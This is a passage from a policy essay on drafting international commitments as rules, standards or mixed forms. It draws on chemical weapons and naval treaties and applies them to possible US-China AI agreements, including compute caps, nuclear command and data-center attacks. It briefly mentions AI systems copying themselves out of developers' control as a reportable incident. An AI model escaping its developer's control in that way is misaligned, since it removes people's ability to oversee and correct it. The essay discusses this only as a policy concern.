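Amending the main text of the Convention is very difficult. Under Article XV, a third of the parties must support holding a conference, a majority of all parties must then vote for the amendment with none voting against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it.

The lists have a faster procedure. Any state can propose a change, which the OPCW's director-general evaluates within 60 days. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation. If it recommends approval and no state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after the director-general notifies the parties. An uncontested change therefore takes about a year.

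The Novichok proposal took almost 20 months from submission to taking effect. The Council endorsed it in January 2019, exactly 90 days after its sponsors submitted it. Russia objected in April, which forced a vote at the November meeting of all the parties, as Arms Control Today's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* reported. Without the objection, the change would have taken effect around October 2019, so Russia delayed it by about eight months. Russia could not block the change alone, because the parties can decide by a two-thirds majority if they fail to reach consensus.

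An agreement between two rivals cannot rely on a majority vote. If either government can object to a change and both must then consent, the fast procedure becomes another negotiation. They could instead let a technical body's change take effect at once and lapse after a year unless both governments confirm it. That would at least cover a new danger while they argued. A government that feared hostile changes would accept this only if the body had an equal number of experts from each side or a chair both trusted.

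The wording has to settle who can propose a change to the list, how long experts have to review it, whether silence counts as approval and where objections go. It should also say what happens to items states already hold when the list changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention didn't explicitly provide for declarations after a change to its lists, so the secretariat had to issue guidance (OPCW, 2020).

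### Safe harbors

Like the 1997 agreements on missile defense, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a safe harbor inside a standard. It requires states to close and destroy, or in some cases convert, their chemical weapons production facilities. These include plants that make Schedule 1 chemicals or other chemicals whose lawful uses don't exceed one tonne a year. A plant with a capacity below one tonne is exempt. So is a plant that makes such a chemical only as an unavoidable by-product, if the chemical is no more than 3 percent of the output and the plant is open to inspection.

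The drafters of a safe harbor must specify what it protects against. The one-tonne exemption protects a plant from destruction, but it doesn't make the product lawful. If a state built ten plants that each made 0.9 tonnes of nerve agent a year, none would be a "production facility", but the nine tonnes would still be chemical weapons because no permitted purpose needs so much. If the exemption also covered the chemical, a state could legally build an arsenal by keeping each plant's output below one tonne a year.

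A safe harbor can also fail because its edges are vague. The Convention permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control", which plainly covers tear gas, but the exception has no list or numerical limit to settle less clear cases. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anesthetic aerosol into a Moscow theater where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died from its effects. Some governments later proposed a decision that using such chemicals as aerosols was not law enforcement. Russia replied, in a statement published by the OPCW (2021), that the new category was artificial and that its examples already fell under drug treaties. The members adopted the decision by vote in 2021. In another statement, published by the OPCW (2022), Russia called the Council's earlier vote an attempt to erode the Convention.

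### A general clause behind a number

An anti-avoidance standard does the opposite and extends a ban. The Washington Naval Treaty had one for merchant ships, which did not count toward the limits on warships. Article XIV forbade peacetime preparations to arm them "for the purpose of converting such ships into vessels of war", but included a safe harbor for strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. Similar wording for gun turrets would have covered Japan's Mogami cruisers.

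A clause like this needs a test for avoidance. If the test is the builder's purpose, the accuser needs evidence of intent, which a rival will hide. If the test is the effect, the clause catches builders who had innocent reasons. Article XIV dealt with this fairly well by tying the purpose to physical preparations, which a foreign officer might see in a shipyard. If the rivals have no court to settle disputes, the clause should also name the evidence an accuser must produce.

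### Rules that yield to a good reason

A presumptive rule applies unless someone shows a strong reason for departing from it. The EU's AI Act uses one for its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that, exceptionally, the model does not pose systemic risk, but the extra duties apply unless the European Commission accepts the argument. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the model.

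A presumption can make a low threshold much less harmful. In the earlier comparison, the low threshold caught nine dangerous projects and 30 harmless ones. Suppose owners can now present evidence before the response, and their evidence excuses 24 of the harmless projects and one of the dangerous ones. Eight dangerous projects and six harmless ones would still face the response.

| Design | Net benefit with inspections | Net benefit with attacks |
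|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | $896 billion | −$660 billion |
| High threshold | $599 billion | $160 billion |
| Low threshold with a presumption | $799 billion | $240 billion |

If the consequence is an inspection, the presumption does more harm than good, because false alarms do too little damage to justify excusing even one dangerous project to avoid them. If the consequence is an attack, the presumption turns the worst option into the best, but only as long as the owners of dangerous projects seldom deceive whoever hears their case. If three of the nine dangerous projects were excused, the high threshold would be better.

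The text must therefore specify who hears the evidence, how strong it must be and what happens until a decision is made. A presumption fails if the accuser judges the excuses and rejects them all, or if the accused judges them and accepts them all. It can also weaken gradually, as the speed limit in Korobkin's example did when judges excused drivers often and unpredictably.

### Whether the standard swallows the rule

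Critics object that once a standard is attached to a rule, every case will be decided under the standard. If a ship below 10,000 tons can still violate a general clause, they argue, builders can no longer rely on the tonnage limit.

The critics overlook how the two parts are joined. Suppose a treaty bans cruisers above 10,000 tons and also any smaller ship built to defeat that limit. Any cruiser above the limit is illegal, whatever its builder intended. The clause on smaller ships creates doubt only below the limit, and a safe harbor for ships under 7,000 tons would confine that doubt to ships between 7,000 and 10,000 tons. Under a presumptive rule, by contrast, every ship below the limit is lawful, and only ships above it are open to argument. If negotiators combine such a clause with a presumptive rule, they create doubt on both sides of the limit, and the critics' objection is then much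 fairer.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is some evidence against the objection. Its lists have guided inspectors since 1997, and its general ban has not made them pointless. If anything, the general ban has needed more support. Kelle recommended that the parties reaffirm it and make clear that it covers more than states using toxic chemicals against each other, because assassins and terrorists had used them too.

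The objection is stronger when two rivals have no judge. If Washington invoked a general clause against every Chinese project just below an agreed number, Beijing would gain nothing by staying below the number. Negotiators could attach a milder consequence to the clause than to the number, so that a government that suspects avoidance may inspect but not retaliate. They could also make the clause burdensome to invoke, for example by requiring the accuser to open a comparable project of its own to the same inspectors.

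## Choosing the form for commitments between rival AI powers

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but they had not limited what either could build. Their leaders have said more than their governments have put in writing, and the two sides' accounts sometimes differ.

### What the two governments have written and said

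The clearest statement came on November 16, 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans need to keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons (The White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The official Chinese summary also included the point, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

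This limit is as conspicuous as Schelling's "no gas", but "control" is a standard. A president who questions advisers for an hour is in control of the decision, and an officer with two minutes to approve a launch a computer recommends arguably is too. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it leaves both countries free to use AI to detect attacks or choose targets. The countries also only affirmed the need for human control, which is weaker than promising to maintain it.

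When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They also endorsed "strategic stability". Liu compares the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and finds that they meant different things by the phrase. She calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", which Bodansky's account of treaty negotiations would predict.

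The September summit in Washington produced a little more. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed giving each other early warning of threats from AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. But the published sentence on the channel doesn't define an incident, require either government to report one or set a deadline. Negotiators could turn that sentence into a rule by adding those details, for example by requiring each government to report within 24 hours any AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control.

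The American and Chinese governments use different terms for AI. The American text, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese one, refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. A treaty that banned "super intelligence" could therefore be read as covering either those systems alone or all AI, including ordinary chatbots.

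In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Euronews' headline that day was *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) attributes the call to keep AI "under human control" to Xi alone, as a remark about what the two countries should do. The only agreement it reports is on an action plan for their relationship in general.

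The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview, but he worded it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first version but probably not the second, since a human would have started the operation. Xinhua's account doesn't mention military AI, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

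| Commitment | Where it appears | Form of the trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Both governments' accounts | Standard, but a conspicuous one | None |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments' texts | No limit, only a procedure | None |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump's remarks | No content yet | None |
| AI "under human control" (November 2026) | Chinese account, as Xi's view | Standard | None |
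| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's interview | Standard of uncertain scope | None |

None of these commitments is a red line, because none threatens a response. More than 200 scientists, former officials and other public figures had asked for much more in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. They urged governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They left governments to choose the lines but suggested some, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on AI that copies itself without permission. Less than a month before the deadline, the United States and China were still far from such an agreement. A deadline also encourages vagueness, because rivals can meet one most quickly by signing words that each can interpret for itself.

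### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think rivals will restrain each other without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, others will sabotage the project, perhaps by spoiling a training run with a covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking a data center. They would have reason to act because that state could dominate them if it succeeded and endanger everybody if it lost control of its AI. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that the leading AI powers are already in it.

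As stated, the threat has a vague trigger, a "destabilizing" project, and an open-ended consequence, which could be anything from a software fault to an air strike. This combination was the least effective of the four designs compared earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend "clearly communicated escalation ladders", more transparency about data centers, and building data centers far from cities. They recognize that the escalation ladders would be hard to achieve. They treat preparing cyberattacks on data centers as a manageable technical task, but class defining escalation thresholds and signaling intent as a "wicked" problem, one without clear boundaries or a final solution.

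The proposal's main weakness is that its deterrent depends on a threshold both sides understand, and covert sabotage makes that threshold harder to learn. If American hackers corrupt a Chinese training run, the engineers may blame a bug, in which case Beijing learns nothing about what Washington will tolerate. Washington could make its limit clear by taking responsibility, but that would invite retaliation.

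An attacker also needs to be fairly sure that the project is dangerous. In the earlier example, a dangerous project would do $100 billion of harm and an attack would cost $40 billion. An attack that is certain to work is worthwhile only if the project has more than a 40 percent chance of being dangerous. If the attack has a 50 percent chance of working, perhaps because the developer keeps copies elsewhere, the threshold rises to 80 percent. Governments rarely have intelligence that good about the purpose of a secret project.

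A defender of the proposal can reply that states will consider sabotage with or without a doctrine for it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. If the threat exists anyway, governments are better off explaining it. This is a good reason to tell a rival which projects would provoke an attack, but it doesn't determine where the threshold should be.

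### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose exact thresholds in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

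A further rule would keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, inside monitored facilities. This supports the training limits fairly well. At the rate used earlier, 16 chips would take about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and about five years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could evade the approval requirement but would struggle to break the ban.

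The ban applies at a hundredth of California's threshold. It would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and an open model from OpenAI that took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they consider a threshold that is too high far worse than one that is too low. Their choice makes sense if missing a dangerous system could mean extinction. A government that considers extinction very unlikely would think the ban mostly stops harmless systems.

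Other parts of the draft are standards. Better methods could make a model dangerous even below the training limit, so the treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. A mathematician who finds a faster way to train weather models may be doing such research without intending to. The article on protective actions, also a standard, would let a state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence take necessary and proportionate action to stop it, whether or not the builder had joined the treaty. Such action could include sabotage and military force, normally after milder measures such as sanctions.

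So the draft is most exact about training runs and least exact about when a state may use force. With no court to judge the evidence, "credible evidence" means evidence that convinces the attacker, and the *Caroline* test for self-defense has the same weakness. Scher and colleagues could answer that a government expecting extinction would attack anyway, and that the article at least calls for trying other measures first. But the article could also give a government with weaker evidence, or another motive, a legal argument for attacking.

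The draft acknowledges other objections to the treaty: it would give up useful AI and America's lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and the political will to adopt it does not exist. The draft also explains why a bargain between two powers would not last by itself. It estimates that an American pause would give the nearest Chinese company about six months to catch up, and that a pause by both countries would probably give the next competitor a couple of years. Any red line that binds only Washington and Beijing therefore needs either an early expiry date or a plan for everyone else.

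### Talking before drawing lines

The September agreement comes closest to a third view, that the two governments need to talk and test systems together before they can draw a useful line. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) argues that the two countries are not ready to slow down but have plenty to discuss. They may not be sending the right people to do it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings also lists questions the new talks would have to settle, including how to treat open-source models, whether China should have access to American models, and how the talks relate to controls on chip exports.

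Shared testing would give the negotiators evidence for choosing a threshold. Each government could run the same tests on its own models and compare the results with the compute used to train them. If most models above 10²⁶ FLOP could help an amateur make a pathogen and few below it could, the negotiators would have a reason to choose that number. At the moment they would have to guess the shares of dangerous and harmless projects on either side of a threshold, as in the earlier examples. Some tests would be hard to share, though, because a good test of whether a model can break into military networks may show a rival how to do it.

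The main criticism is that talks can replace restraint. Before the Washington summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, saw little hope of a deal. Even willing governments negotiate slowly. Talks over missile defense in the 1990s lasted almost four years. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double about 13 times in four years, a roughly 10,000-fold increase. Talks can also weaken the side with the complaint, as Podvig thought they had weakened Russia.

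Advocates of talking first can still support some commitments before the talks succeed. Incident reports and test results are useful on their own, and exchanging them would show whether the two governments can keep a small promise.

### Starting with principles

For domestic regulation, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that a government begin with broad requirements, such as that advanced AI be "safe and secure", and replace them with specific rules as practice matures. Specific rules written early would soon be out of date and might encourage companies to tick boxes. Broad requirements let developers, who know most about their systems, look for good safety practices, which the regulator can later make compulsory.

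In the meantime, Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators and independent experts closely oversee how developers follow the principles, and that the government urgently hire people able to do this. They also allow for some rules from the beginning, because the right amount of detail differs from one requirement to another.

Some of their assumptions hold even more strongly between rivals. They assume that people understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators lack information. Beijing knows even less about an American laboratory than an American regulator does. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and a rival's incentives differ even more.

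But the advice depends on a regulator that can judge whether a company's practice is good enough, even if it couldn't have written the rule in advance. If a company interprets "safe" too generously, the regulator tells it so and the company changes its practice. Neither Washington nor Beijing would give the other that authority. The advice also assumes that companies can cope with uncertain requirements. That assumption fails for rival powers, because a wrong guess about a red line can start a crisis. Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules may be preferable if their assumptions are wrong.

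Part of the advice still applies within each country. The American and Chinese governments can both impose principles on their own companies and learn which practices work. If both come to require, for example, that developers test whether models can help with biological weapons before releasing them, they could make that practice a rule between them without either changing much.

For other commitments, the order should largely be reversed. Two rivals can begin with narrow rules about information, such as a duty to announce large training runs, because an error in such a rule does little harm. They can add broader standards once a commission has settled some easy disputes between them. A broad promise made before then would leave each government to supervise its own compliance.

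### Five commitments

The best form for a commitment depends on how often the conduct occurs, how much harm an error does, how much the rival can see, how fast the technology changes and how easily someone could evade an exact limit. It therefore differs across five commitments that the two governments might make.

| Commitment | Frequency | Harm from an error | Visible to the rival? | Speed of change | Room for evasion | Form |
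|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing large training runs | Dozens a year | Small | Partly | Fast | Moderate | Rule with a low threshold and yearly updates |
| Capping training compute | A few runs a year near the cap | Large | Partly | Fast | Large | Exact cap, plus a general clause that leads only to inspection |
| Keeping humans in nuclear decisions | Almost never | Catastrophic | Hardly at all | Slow | Moderate | Simple ban, plus a standard for what counts as a decision |
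| Not attacking data centers | Rarely | Very large | Physical attacks yes, cyberattacks often not | Slow | Large for cyberattacks | Rule for physical attacks, standard for cyberattacks |
| Halting AI that largely automates AI research | Continuously | Very large | Hardly at all | Very fast | Large | Standard for now, with agreed warning signs |

Advance notice of training runs is the easiest commitment to write as a rule. A developer might have to give 30 days' notice of any run expected to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including its location, size and dates. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests, including the launch and impact areas. The agreement made a test less likely to be mistaken for an attack, but it didn't restrict testing.

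A cap on compute needs a more complicated form because developers have many ways to produce a capable model with less training. Three drafts of such a cap appear below.

An exact rule that no system may launch a nuclear weapon without a human order would be useful mainly as an instruction to each country's officers and contractors. It wouldn't serve the usual purpose of helping to catch cheating, because no nuclear power will let a rival inspect its command software. Precise wording didn't help to catch cheating with Mitchell's tankers either. But each government has its own reason to comply, since a mistaken launch would bring retaliation on its own cities. The standard should add that the person giving the order must have enough time and information to refuse. Otherwise, a country could keep a human in the process who approves whatever the computer recommends. A threat would add little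 to this commitment, because neither side could tell when to carry it out.

A promise not to attack data centers has a precedent in a 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every January since 1992, the two countries have exchanged lists of the installations it covers. A similar list of data centers would make clear which sites are off limits, and large data centers are hard to hide from satellites anyway. Cyberattacks need a standard, such as a ban on "serious damage or disruption", because governments constantly break into each other's computers, so a rule against every intrusion would be broken almost immediately.

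This promise conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, and with the protective actions in the draft treaty. A government can't assure its rival that a data center is safe from attack and also threaten to destroy it if the work inside becomes dangerous. An exception for "dangerous projects" would greatly weaken the promise, since the attacker would decide which projects qualified. The two governments could instead protect only listed sites that are open to inspection, which would make each state choose between protection and secrecy.

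Halting automated AI research is the hardest of the five. Scher and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, producing far more capable systems within months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. A halt therefore has to come early, but "largely automates" has no agreed measure. Suppose AI writes 95 percent of a laboratory's code and runs all its experiments, while employees choose which experiments to run. AI does almost all the research if we count lines of code, but almost none if we count decisions. The laboratory could also easily evade any exact percentage by paying people to click "approve".

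So this commitment comes closest to the situation Schuett and colleagues had in mind, where nobody yet knows what the right rule would be. The governments could adopt a standard and list warning signs that would lead to consultation and inspection, such as a system that has worked for a week without a human decision, or a large share of a laboratory's computers running experiments that no employee designed. This would only weakly restrain a government that expects automated research to decide its power relative to its rival. It has little reason to stop at a line it can't locate, and even less when the consequence is so mild. A harsher consequence would be worse, because each side would judge the other's secret research by its own reading of "largely". Shared tests would be most valuable here, since they might produce a measure that both governments could use in a rule.

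### One cap in three drafts

Suppose the two governments decide to cap training compute. As a rule, the commitment might read:

> Neither party shall train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting all stages of training. If one party exceeds this limit, the other may exceed it too, 30 days after giving notice.

As a standard, it might read:

> Neither party shall train an AI model that endangers the other's security. If one party does so, the other may take proportionate measures.

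A mixed version is longer:

> 1. Neither party shall train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting all stages of training. If one party exceeds this limit, the other may exceed it too, 30 days after giving notice.
> 2. Neither party shall train a smaller model with the abilities that the limit in article 1 exists to prevent. An annex lists those abilities.
> 3. A party that suspects a breach may send inspectors to the site within ten days. It must give its evidence to a joint commission and let the other party inspect one of its own sites of similar size. Training stops during the inspection, for at most 20 days.
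> 4. If inspectors confirm a breach of article 2, the parties shall negotiate a new limit. If they have not agreed within 60 days, either may withdraw.
> 5. Article 2 does not apply to models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose China trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is lawful under the rule, and Washington has no complaint if it knows the true figure. But if American analysts can estimate compute only to within 10 percent, they know only that the total is between about 8.9 × 10²⁵ and 10.9 × 10²⁵. The two governments may then dispute the count even though they agree on the limit, and the rule has no procedure for settling that dispute.

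Under the standard, the size of the training run doesn't show whether Beijing complied. Beijing says the model is for scientific research, Washington says it could break into American networks, and both may be right. Beijing also couldn't have known before training how Washington would react, and that uncertainty might have led it to build a smaller model or hide this one.

The mixed version lets inspectors count the operations and test for the abilities in the annex. If they find nothing, the model is lawful, and the inspection has delayed China by up to 20 days. Washington could abuse the process by demanding an inspection of every large run, but each demand would open an American site to Chinese inspectors.

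In the second incident, Chinese researchers find a method that needs only a twentieth of the compute. They can match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using 5 × 10²⁴, which the rule allows. They could also train up to the limit and lawfully build a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the old method. The United States could only ask for a new limit, and China, with the better method, would have little reason to agree.

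The standard does cover the new model, because its wording doesn't depend on how the model was built. This is the main advantage of leaving the trigger open. But the standard gives Washington no way to discover the method, and a small training run is easier to hide than a large one.

The mixed version fails here too, because article 5 exempts the model. That exemption protects small developers from suspicion, but its threshold was based on the old methods. If the researchers had reduced the compute by only a factor of five, to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, article 2 would have covered the model. The drafters could make the exemption expire every year unless both sides renew it, or lower the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP, which would subject many more models to inspection. Neither change would make China negotiate seriously under article 4, since China might prefer to withdraw and keep its advantage. But both governments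 would at least know that the old limit no longer worked.

In the third incident, American satellites photograph a new building in China with enough electricity for 50,000 chips, and an intercepted message mentions a run "over the line". Analysts estimate a 30 percent chance that a dangerous project there exceeds the limit. The rule allows the United States to respond to a breach but doesn't specify how certain it must be that one has occurred. The run may finish while Washington waits for proof, but if Washington gives notice that it will exceed the limit itself, it will probably have ended an agreement that China was keeping.

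The standard is most dangerous in this case. It allows "proportionate measures" and leaves Washington to decide what they are. With the earlier figures, a 30 percent chance is too low to justify an attack, but a slightly more alarmed official could look at the same evidence and put the chance above 40 percent. Beijing, which knows what is in the building, might not realize that Washington was considering an attack.

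Under the mixed version, Washington can send inspectors. If an effective inspection costs $0.1 billion and $100 billion is at stake, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a dangerous project exceeds 0.1 percent. If opening an American site would also give away secrets worth $2 billion, that threshold rises to only about 2 percent. The ten-day wait for inspectors is probably an acceptable risk. At the rate used earlier, 50,000 chips would take about 58 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors who arrived early in the run could stop it in time.

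China might refuse to let the inspectors in, and the mixed draft doesn't specify what would happen then. The drafters should add that refusing an inspection for more than ten days counts as exceeding the limit. Washington may be unable to prove how many operations a hidden computer has performed, but both governments would know whether China had let the inspectors in.
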